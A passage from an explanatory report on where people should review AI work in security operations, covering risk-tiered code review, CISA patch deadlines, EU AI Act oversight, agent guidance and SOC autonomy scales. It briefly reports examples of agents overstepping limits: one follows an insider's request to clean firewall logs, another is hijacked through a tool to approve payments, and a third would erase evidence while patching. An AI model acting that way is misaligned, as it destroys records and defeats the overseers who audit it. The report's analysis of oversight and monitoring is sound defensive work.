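| Cryptography | Cryptography specialist, from outside if necessary | Is the method sound, and who can read the keys? |
| Dependencies (packages of outside code) | Security or platform engineer | Is this the genuine package, and what does it run when installed? |
| Build and deployment pipeline | The team that runs the pipeline | Does the change expose secrets or let code skip a check? |
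| Ordinary features | Any developer other than the requester | Does it do what the users need? |
| Spelling and help pages | AI review and tests, with a sample for people | Did anything else change? |

Cryptography shows why a reviewer's expertise matters more than the number of reviewers. A program that encrypts messages insecurely can still encrypt and decrypt them without errors, so it passes its tests and looks fine to most developers.

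Software can assign reviewers by file path, so that any change in the payments folder goes to a payments engineer. This rule would have missed the shop's one-line change, which was in a general settings file, so it also needs to cover shared settings. Any reviewer should be able to move a change up a tier, but agents should not be able to move one down.

The number of specialists has to grow with the number of changes. At the rate He and colleagues observed, 100 developers would open about 4,430 pull requests a month. If 5% of these are risky and a specialist spends 45 minutes on each, the work takes 166 hours a month, or slightly more than one full-time job. At the earlier rate, it would have taken 80 hours. If the company spread the 166 hours evenly across all pull requests, each would get just over two minutes of review.

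In 2026, after a series of outages on its retail website, Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the Financial Times. One outage lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out.

In its published response, Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

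Roytburg (2026), in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, presents this denial alongside internal documents that journalists obtained. The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing, and the later one no longer mentioned "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Given these documents, Amazon probably at least considered tighter review, but they don't show whether the sign-off rule ever took effect.

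The reported version has drawbacks as a rule for other companies. It would delay a junior engineer's AI-assisted change to a help page but not a senior engineer's AI-assisted change to payments. It would also cover nearly everything at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where about 90% of pull requests were eventually labeled as AI-written. The "controlled friction" for critical systems is closer to risk-tiered review.

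If Amazon's account is right, a sign-off on AI-written code would also have missed the incident the company acknowledges. The engineer's plan was wrong because it relied on wrong advice, and someone could have caught the error by checking the plan against a current source. Amazon blames systems that let one team's error spread further than it should have, which is an argument for limiting the scale of a change as well as reviewing it.

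### AI-found flaws and AI-written patches

AI can also search existing code for vulnerabilities and write patches for them. A person then has to decide whether each vulnerability is real and whether the patch removes it without breaking something else.

The first decision matters because AI reviewers tend to find fault with correct code. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reviewers mostly read and searched the code, and the best model ran it in fewer than one in ten steps. A team can require the AI to provide a working demonstration, such as a test that uses an old reset link to get into a dummy account. The person then checks whether an attacker could do the same in the real shop, since the demonstration may have worked only because the AI switched off one of the shop's protections.

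A person should approve any report before it goes to another company or an open-source project. A false report makes the maintainers do the checking that the sender skipped. A genuine report published too early reveals an unfixed flaw to attackers, and the sender can't take it back.

This checking can create a backlog quickly. Suppose an AI scanner produces 300 reports a week, a fifth of them real, and each takes half an hour to check. A team with 60 hours a week can check 120, so the queue grows by 180. After four weeks, 720 reports are waiting, and about 144 of them describe real vulnerabilities that nobody at the company has confirmed. If software discards the reports that have no working demonstration, the team may keep up, but it risks losing some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Otherwise, the team should check reports about internet-facing systems first and slow the scanner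 down.

Patches need more careful review than their size suggests. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worse on bug fixes than on new features, even after allowing for size and other differences. Their estimate implies that an AI reviewer that would catch 70% of the bugs in a new feature would catch about 55% in a comparable bug fix. They suspect that the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it changes. The shop's patch could pass such a review because it does fix the reset links. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, so she should check separately what else the patch affects.

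Deadlines leave less time for this. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. It noted that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on systems that lack it. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the system?
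- Is the flaw on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control?

When a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies must fix it within three days, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. They must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for its own matching rules.

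A three-day deadline is a large change from current practice. CISA officials cited Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on the agency's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run that list and now works for the security vendor runZero, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline today, and he expects such deadlines to be frequent.

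In CISA's analysis of one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. If that is typical, agencies can keep human review of urgent patches by moving reviewers off work that can wait. Usually, the software's supplier will have written and reviewed the patch, and the agency has to test and install it. If the flaw is in a component built into the agency's own software, the agency also has to change and review that software within the three days, and an AI-written patch could save time there.

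An agency can also gain time for review by limiting the danger first. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, says the deadline can change if the agency takes the system off the internet. This makes sense for a system people can do without for a day or two. For one that pays benefits, the agency may prefer a quick review and a staged release, with someone ready to reverse the patch.

The person who approves an urgent patch should also check that someone has saved the evidence. CISA's implementation guidance tells agencies to collect evidence from the affected system and then apply the patch, both within 24 hours of the flaw being added to the list. Some of that evidence exists only in memory and disappears when the system restarts. An AI agent that installed the patch within minutes would meet the deadline but could erase this evidence, leaving investigators unable to tell whether an attacker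 had got in first.

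## What laws and public guidance require

Most official advice on where people should check an AI's work is voluntary, although CISA's patching deadlines bind US federal agencies. The main exception is the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems, but that category probably leaves out most security tools.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

High-risk systems include certain uses of AI in employment, education and border control. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider, which supplies the system, has to design it accordingly. The deployer, which uses the system, assigns people to oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

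- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Almost all of the article's requirements concern what a person must be able to do, not when she must do it. An AI could act without approval and still comply, as long as someone can monitor it, reverse its actions and stop it, and the risk doesn't require stricter oversight. The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but doesn't specify when that means approval before action.

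The EU AI Act requires human approval for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks people out of a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

A safe state is harder to define for a security tool than for most machines. If a supervisor stops an AI that is wrongly isolating laptops, the AI may also stop blocking a real attack elsewhere. The provider could design the stop button so that existing blocks stay in place and new alerts go to analysts.

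Article 14 of the AI Act imposes only a weak duty on automation bias, because it requires that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias but sets no minimum catch rate. Awareness may not help much. In Bono's trial, analysts who knew roughly how often the phishing agent was right still missed much of the phishing it had cleared. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers.

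None of these duties applies yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. It takes effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Whether it covers security tools

Annex III contains two categories that might include a security tool: critical infrastructure and employment.

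The critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger many people's lives and health. A recital explains a law but doesn't impose duties of its own.

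*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from the high-risk category. The Commission classes an AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but an AI that only sorts the centre's login alerts would fall outside the category. Different legal duties can therefore apply to two systems in the same data centre.

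The word "solely" leaves some difficult cases. Suppose a water company buys an AI that detects intruders on its network and also closes a valve when the pressure looks dangerous. Closing the valve protects people and equipment from physical harm, so the vendor could hardly call the whole product a cybersecurity tool. The case is less clear for an AI that only disconnects hacked pump controllers, because its purpose is cybersecurity but a mistaken disconnection could injure someone. According to McCann FitzGerald, another reason to class an AI as high-risk is that it controls a system that performs a safety function. That might apply here if the pump controller runs an emergency shutdown.

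The employment category matters more for insider-threat tools, which look for employees who may be stealing data or helping an attacker. Suppose a tool learns each employee's habits and gives everyone a daily risk score. A clerk who has just resigned downloads 3,000 customer records, and her score jumps from 8 to 92. She may be taking the records to a competitor or preparing them for her replacement.

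Annex III's employment category includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The law firm Cuatrecasas says the draft guidelines interpret this category broadly. Some Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk label, for example because they only do preparatory work, but a system that profiles people can't. The cybersecurity exclusion concerns critical infrastructure, so a vendor can't simply apply it to employment.

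The vendor could still argue that its tool falls outside Annex III because it is meant to protect data, not to evaluate workers. Profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system already falls within Annex III. The vendor's argument is fairly strong for a tool that flags one strange login, such as the clerk's apparent trip to Singapore. It is much weaker for a tool that ranks named employees by their behaviour, and weaker still if managers use the ranking to discipline people.

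A company that buys a ranking tool should probably plan to meet Article 14. The analyst would need to see which behaviour raised the clerk's score and be able to disregard the score. The company should also have a person approve any suspension or report to the clerk's manager based on the score, although Article 14 doesn't expressly require this.

The guidelines may change these answers. The European Commission says that its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them.

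### Which actions need approval under the voluntary guidance

In the joint guidance on AI agents described earlier, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies call for a person's approval before high-impact actions, such as outgoing network connections. They also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

The agencies probably don't mean that literally, since they would have little reason to recommend approval for high-impact actions if agents were never involved in them. A literal reading would keep agents out of much SOC work, because logs often contain sensitive data and containment can disrupt a business. ASD was more encouraging in July 2026, when it said agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand them as confidence grows. An agent that can only search logs would be a sensible start,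 with containment added later.

The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement is a useful filter but not a review gate in the sense used here.

Separate advice covers operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment. Nine bodies in seven countries signed CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). SC World's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance ends by stressing human-in-the-loop decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. The failsafes matter because a plant may become dangerous before a person can answer an approval request.

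The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the most specific advice on checkpoints. It recommends approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as sending a message or making a payment. It also recommends approval when an agent does something unusual, such as opening a database outside its normal work. This last check could catch actions that nobody thought to put on an approval list. For example, if an AI that sorts login alerts opens the payroll database, the software could stop it until an analyst has reviewed the action.

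IMDA includes a case study of Dayos, a vendor that uses its own AI agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets and access requests | The agent proposes, the employee confirms, and a reviewer later audits a sample |
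| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes and permission changes | People do the work without the agent |

The scoring method is sensible, but Dayos may have put password resets in the wrong group. It treats them as fully reversible and relies on the employee to confirm the agent's proposal. If an intruder is already using the employee's account, the intruder can confirm it instead. Dayos can reset the password again after the audit, but it can't take back files the intruder has copied. Access requests have the same weakness, and it isn't obvious how they differ from the permission changes that Dayos doesn't let the agent handle.

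The World Economic Forum published advice on AI in cyber security in May 2026. According to Daily Security Review's *WEF*, it recommends that people oversee containment and other response steps that could cause a chain of failures across production systems. An organisation following this advice would want a person involved before an AI isolates a domain controller, but probably not before it isolates one office laptop. The Forum also warns that an AI can miss threats when its security data is incomplete. Overseeing containment would not reveal those missed threats.

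The US standards agency NIST hasn't finished its own guidance. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft from December 2025. The comment period has closed, and the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the draft adds suggestions to the outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. One of the framework's outcomes is that the organisation contains incidents. The organisation still has to decide whether an AI may isolate a server without a person's approval, because the outcome alone doesn't settle that.

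### What the reviewer needs

The joint guidance recommends that developers build in approval, supervision and audit, along with a way to reverse what the agent did.

IMDA gives more detail about the approval request, which it says should be short and clear and explain the risk, without long logs or raw data. Explaining the risk would help reviewers judge the single-line commands that many coding agents show. But in a SOC, the request should also link to the evidence, since a summary can hide a failed search.

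IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a complicated plan instead of only approving or rejecting it. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason for either decision. This avoids making approval easier than rejection, but writing the reason takes time the team may not have during an attack.

The framework describes how the technology company Tencent handles approvals in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a type of command. After the first approval, the user no longer reviews each command unless CodeBuddy flags one as suspicious and asks again. The protection therefore depends on how well the software detects suspicious commands.

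IMDA also says that an agent should not act when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable. Under the joint guidance, agents should similarly stop and pass uncertain cases to people. This is a good default for payments and deletions, but doing nothing can be dangerous when an attack needs to be contained. A SOC that follows this advice needs someone on call, or it should let the AI isolate ordinary laptops without approval.

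IMDA says organisations should check the reviewers too. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long each review takes, since very quick responses may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. A low override rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, and IMDA doesn't suggest inserting known errors to test for it.

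### What the records should contain

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record approvals. Other articles of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a short time for security work, because if an intruder goes unnoticed for eight months, the log of how the AI judged the first alert may be gone.

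The joint guidance recommends more detailed records but gives no retention period. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to record the instructions an agent received, the tools it used, the information it retrieved, its decisions and actions, and changes to its identity and privileges.

Agents should have no write access to the logs. In one example from the guidance, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because it has permission to.

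A complete log can still mislead an auditor. In another example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because a trusted agent took every action. An auditor would need to know who or what gave the agent its instructions. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person. That record would help if the attacker hadn't also stolen that person's identity.

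An AI's written reasoning is less reliable evidence. IMDA warns that it may not accurately reflect why the agent acted. A log entry such as "I checked the clerk's travel records" is useful mainly if the log also contains the search and its results.

Agents can produce logs that are too long and repetitive to review. IMDA suggests prioritizing high-risk activities and ensuring that nobody can delete the record of a failure. In another of its case studies, the vendor Terminal 3 also records the actions its software blocked. A SOC could also record the isolations that an analyst refused, because it needs those records to calculate how often the AI was wrong.

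### What the organisation still has to decide

| | Actions that need approval | What the reviewer must be able to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems only) | Actions based on remote biometric identification | Understand, override and stop the system | Events, logged automatically |
| Joint guidance on agents (voluntary) | High-impact actions | Interrupt the agent and reverse its actions | Instructions, tool use, decisions, actions and privilege changes |
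| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Understand the request and have the expertise to judge it | Actions and decisions, in logs that preserve failures |

Two companies could follow the same guidance and still require human approval for different actions. One might call disabling an executive's account high-impact, while the other lets the AI do it because an administrator can restore access in minutes. The documents give no figure for how many computers an AI may isolate, how much a mistake may cost or how confident the AI must be. A single threshold would suit few organisations, since isolating ten laptops could close a small clinic but would hardly affect a large bank.

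The company should therefore define these terms for itself before turning on the AI. "High-impact" could mean any action that affects more than five computers, any server, or any account that can change other people's access. An engineer can build that definition into the software, and an auditor can check whether the software followed it. Maturity models can help assess whether the company has done this, but they don't supply the definition either.

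The company also has to decide who can change the definition. The joint guidance leaves this to designers or operators, while IMDA also lets users set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules blocked fewer unrequested actions, which is a reason for caution. A SOC could let an analyst add approval requirements for her own work but require someone else's agreement before she removes one.

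## Scales that grade how much the AI does alone

Once an organisation has decided what its AI may do without approval, it may want to compare itself with others, and vendors and researchers offer maturity models for that purpose. Many of these models use autonomy levels, which rank AI systems by how much they do without a person. Such a scale can describe a system well, but calling it a maturity model implies that a higher level is better.

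### Levels borrowed from driving

Most of these scales copy J3016, a standard from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering. At Level 2 the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car takes over safety-critical functions under certain conditions. At Level 4 it handles all of them, but only in certain areas and weather, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere.

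In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, says the standard gave regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers a shared vocabulary. He proposes six similar levels for AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) also has six levels, with vulnerability scanners and scripted attacks near the bottom and AI agents that adjust their own strategy higher up.

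The driving standard only partly fits security, because some security actions have no safe fallback. A Level 4 car is autonomous only within the conditions its maker specifies, and it needs a fallback, such as stopping at the roadside, for when it can't continue. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) replaces the driving conditions with the limits within which a policy is valid, and the fallback with a return to an earlier stable state. That return is possible after isolating a laptop, but not after deleting a log that has no copy.

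### Five levels for a SOC

The most detailed academic scale for security operations comes from Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*.

| Level | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|
| 0: Manual | Analysts read raw logs and isolate computers by hand |
| 1: AI-assisted | Software scores alerts by severity, and analysts decide what to do |
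| 2: Semi-autonomous | A SOAR platform starts isolating infected computers but waits for approval on critical servers and privileged accounts |
| 3: Conditionally autonomous | The AI deletes phishing emails and isolates computers while analysts supervise |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The AI contains ransomware, starts the recovery and updates its own detection models, and analysts audit it periodically |

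Levels 2, 3 and 4 roughly correspond to approval, supervision and audit, though the paper's labels are inconsistent. The Level 3 heading includes "human-in-the-loop", but the text under it describes an analyst on the loop. The Level 2 example contains two kinds of oversight, one for ordinary computers and another for critical servers. At Level 4, the AI changes its own detection models without anyone checking each change, although one bad change could affect every computer the SOC protects.

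### The vendors' versions

Darktrace, which sells AI security products, has a five-level AI Maturity Model that runs from manual operations (L0) through automation rules (L1), AI assistance (L2) and AI collaboration (L3) to AI delegation (L4). In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance republished Darktrace's article about the model, *Introducing the AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* (Iddya, 2026). Iddya is a senior director of product marketing at Darktrace. Although the page carries a notice that Darktrace published the text first, a reader who finds the model there could easily mistake it for the Alliance's own standard.

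The levels suit Darktrace's business, which is selling specialised security AI. Iddya places generative AI that needs close checking at L2 and reserves L3 and L4 for "specialized" AI agent systems, giving generative AI only limited uses at L3. A company that relies on a general-purpose model would struggle to get past L2, however good that model's record. Iddya says the maturity model draws on nearly 10,000 deployments, but they are all of Darktrace's products, and the article gives no error rates for any level.

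SentinelOne, another security vendor, describes a similar scale in *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination*. The company is more cautious about the top level, which it calls hypothetical and says may depend on artificial general intelligence.

| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Darktrace | SentinelOne | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI advises | Fixed rules automate some work | Fixed rules can quarantine a computer | AI acts after a person approves each action |
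| 2 | AI waits for approval of critical actions | AI helps with research and triage | AI helps analysts investigate | AI carries out a plan that a person approved |
| 3 | AI contains attacks under supervision | AI investigates fully and makes some decisions | AI takes low-risk actions, such as forcing a new login | AI acts within set boundaries |
| 4 | AI runs most of the SOC | AI does most tasks and makes most decisions | AI runs every process | AI acts widely while people watch for anomalies |

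Reavis adds a Level 5, at which the AI can set its own goals, and says it isn't appropriate for companies today.

A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim to offer "Level 3" unless the vendor names the scale. Mohsin and colleagues place an AI that isolates laptops under supervision at Level 3, but at SentinelOne's Level 3, people make the broader containment decisions. In SentinelOne's Level 1 example, a fixed rule can quarantine a computer without human approval, which is a bigger step than the tickets and fresh logins that the AI handles alone at Level 3. So SentinelOne's scale measures how advanced the technology is more than how much a person reviews.

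### A formula for autonomy

Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy an AI should have on a task:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI. Each runs from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. More complexity or risk lowers autonomy, and more trust raises it. Human involvement, H, is whatever remains:

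H = 1 − A

Suppose an AI proposes to isolate a domain controller. The task has a complexity of 0.6 and the maximum risk of 1, analysts' trust in the AI is 0.9, and both weights are 0.5. Then

A = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1)(1 − 0.9) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92

Mohsin and colleagues assign autonomy values (A) of about 0.9 to 1.0 to Level 4. The AI would have full autonomy over an isolation with the highest possible risk, and human involvement would be 0.08. If trust were 0.7, the same isolation would be at Level 3. If trust were 0.8, A would be 0.84, which falls in a gap between the ranges for Levels 3 and 4.

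When the two weights add up to 1, the weighted sum of complexity and risk can't exceed 1, so A can't fall below T however high the risk or complexity. An AI with a trust of 0.9 therefore reaches Level 4 for every action it could take, including shutting down a furnace. With full trust, 1 − T is zero, so A is 1 whatever the risk.

An AI can earn a high trust score while often being wrong, because the paper defines trust as a weighted average of three things: how well the AI explains itself, its past performance and how little uncertainty there is. Suppose the three count equally, and an AI has perfect explanations, no uncertainty and a performance score of 0.7. Its trust is 0.9. If the performance score is the share of its past verdicts that were right, this AI is wrong 30% of the time and still gets full autonomy over the domain controller. Skipping review would be reasonable if the AI made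 no errors, but in the earlier production database example, a review gate on an AI that was wrong this often would save $42,000 per proposal and cost about $3,500.

The weights cause a separate problem because each can be anything from 0 to 1 and the paper sets no limit on their sum. If both are 1 and analysts have no trust in the AI, the formula gives A = 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 for the domain controller isolation. Human involvement is then 1.6, although both quantities are supposed to stay between 0 and 1. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would fix this, but it would also guarantee that autonomy never falls below trust. A company that used the formula would need a separate cap on autonomy for its most harmful actions, which would apply regardless of how much analysts trust the AI and serve the same purpose as an approval list.

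The paper's examples are more cautious than its formula. In them, a person approves the isolation of critical servers at Level 2, and the paper's discussion keeps company-wide containment under human oversight. The examples are a better guide than the formula because Mohsin and colleagues don't suggest values for the weights or a procedure for scoring trust. Two companies could therefore put the same AI at different levels by choosing different numbers.

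### Whether more autonomy means less human control

In the second equation, H = 1 − A, any increase in autonomy reduces human involvement by the same amount. Mohsin and colleagues first describe this as a tendency, which is plausible, but the equation makes it true by definition.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues against this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a system can have a lot of both. For example, a modern camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. Shneiderman criticizes J3016 for keeping automation and control on a single line.

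In one SOC, an AI might isolate laptops without approval while an analyst watches a live list of isolations and can reverse any of them with one click. The AI's autonomy and human control are both high. In another SOC, the AI might need approval for every action, but a tired analyst approves 200 requests without reading them. Both are low in this case, yet the equation would give the second SOC the higher score for human involvement.

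Some evidence from coding suggests that people can keep intervening as they hand over more. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's study of Claude Code, in which new users let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. If H = 1 − A held, interventions should have become rarer.

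The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious about the same study and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. These users may also have set harder tasks, which would need more correction, and an interruption doesn't show that the user caught a mistake. The figures are a reason to doubt the equation, but they don't show that oversight improved.

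Shneiderman accepts that some systems, such as airbags and pacemakers, have to work without human control because they act too fast for a person to intervene. He says these systems need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. The same reasoning could support automatic containment of fast-moving ransomware, provided the company has done the testing.

### What the simulated case study tested

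Mohsin and colleagues illustrate their framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT models. It worked in a simulated SOC that protected a fictional port with 55 virtual machines. In exercises against ten defenders, four attackers tried to falsify readings from the shipping channel's depth sensors, disrupt a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and interfere with driverless trains. CyberAlly sorted alerts, gathered evidence and suggested responses in a chat channel. It worked mostly at Level 2, where a person had to approve major actions, and moved to Level 3 for some low-risk tasks.

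| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

The improvements are large, but the paper doesn't explain where the "before" figures come from or describe a comparison group that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly. The defenders may also have improved with practice from one exercise to the next. The paper calls misclassifications "rare" without giving a number, and it doesn't report how many attacks CyberAlly missed, so the drop in false positives may not mean triage became more accurate.

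The exercises tested a useful assistant more than the framework. The paper reports no values of A, H or T from them, so they can't show whether the formula picks the right level. They also don't compare levels on the same task or test the continuous full autonomy described at Level 4. During the simulated attack on the trains, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers before it suggested a wider inspection. Isolating controllers on a real railway could hurt people, so someone responsible for the trains should approve that step.

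### Is autonomy the same as maturity?

Suppose two banks use the same AI. The first lets it isolate domain controllers without approval because a salesperson recommended doing so. The second tested its reviewers, found that they catch 80% of wrong isolations, and kept requiring their approval. The first bank would score higher on a maturity scale that puts delegation at the top.

The main objection to using autonomy scales as maturity models is that they count less review as progress, whether or not the review was doing any good. Vendors draw the scale this way, and so does an academic paper, *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025), which shows a maturity model that rises from manual work to full autonomy. Shneiderman quotes an earlier criticism of autonomy levels, a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found them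 attractive but unproductive as a basis for planning development.

The alternative is to grade what an AI can do separately from what it is allowed to do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, set out a method for this at ExxonMobil, where they work. They first grade the AI's capability from 1 to 5, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. They then assess the risk, including whether anyone could reverse the AI's actions, and lower the permitted level if the risk is unacceptable. If it is still unacceptable at the lowest level, they redesign the system.

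Under this method, an AI capable of Level 4 work might stay at Level 2 permanently without being judged immature. Zheng and colleagues kept one of their own AI agents, used for data engineering, below the level it could handle. They contrast a coding agent, whose saved changes a developer can undo, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical process. They expect most real uses to stay within the lowest three of their five levels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not increase with capability.

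Defenders of the vendors' scales can reply that the higher levels assume a reliable AI and change human oversight without removing it. Iddya says that people keep full control in the early stages, and that at L3 and L4 the AI acts "within defined bounds" while people provide strategic oversight. SentinelOne's Level 3 leaves higher-risk decisions to analysts. The reply has some merit, because removing a reviewer can improve results. In Bono's trial, the phishing agent alone was right more often than the analysts who saw its verdicts. A company that stopped asking people to check the agent's "malicious" verdicts on similar emails might make fewer mistakes overall.

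But the reply works only if a company has to show that its AI is reliable before it moves up. Otherwise, a company can reach the top level by assuming that its AI is reliable. "Strategic oversight" also needs a definition. If it means a quarterly policy meeting, nobody there will notice a wrongly closed alert.

### Conditions for moving up

| Model | What has to change before the AI gets more autonomy | Can an auditor check it? |
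|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | The company trusts specialised AI with more decisions | No |
| SentinelOne | The technology improves and the company invests in it | No |
| Mohsin and colleagues | The trust score rises | Only if the company decides how to score trust |
| Reavis | More senior people approve | Yes, but this shows who agreed, not whether the AI is right |

Triage coverage is the only figure on Darktrace's *The AI Maturity Model for Cybersecurity* page that comes close to a measure. It rises from under 25% of alerts to all of them. But it counts how many alerts someone or something examined, so an AI that examined every alert and called them all harmless would have full coverage. Darktrace also offers a self-assessment in a white paper, which readers must fill in a form to download.

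Reavis acknowledges the gap, asking what an audit of an autonomy level would look like and what evidence would demonstrate compliance. He treats autonomy as a property of a single system and maturity as a property of the organisation, which determines whether it can run that system safely. This distinction avoids the main objection, because a mature organisation can choose a low level of autonomy.

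A scale can set measurable conditions for giving an AI more autonomy. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) gives AI agents four job titles, from "Intern", which can only read data, through "Junior" and "Senior" to "Principal", which acts alone within an approved area. An agent needs at least four weeks as a Junior and more than 95% accuracy to become a Senior, then eight weeks as a Senior and more than 99% accuracy to become a Principal. Both promotions also require security tests, approval from named people and a record free of critical incidents. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

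These conditions are a clear improvement, but the first accuracy test is flawed. At the Junior level, the framework measures accuracy by the share of recommendations that people accept, and people may accept bad ones, as most of Anthropic's testers did. A tired team could promote an unreliable agent by approving everything it proposes. The company should instead compare the agent's recommendations with what investigations later find.

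The minimum periods don't guarantee enough evidence either. Eight weeks could be plenty for common actions, but at the four database isolations a year assumed earlier, an agent would propose fewer than one on average in that time. A minimum number of checked cases would be a better condition than a number of weeks. The "no critical incidents" rule also has a weakness, because an attack that the agent missed and nobody discovered would not count against the agent.

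Josh Woodruff, who wrote the article, runs a company that sells help implementing the framework. The Alliance has since built the four levels into *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents that it released for open peer review in June.

### Why one level for a whole organisation misleads

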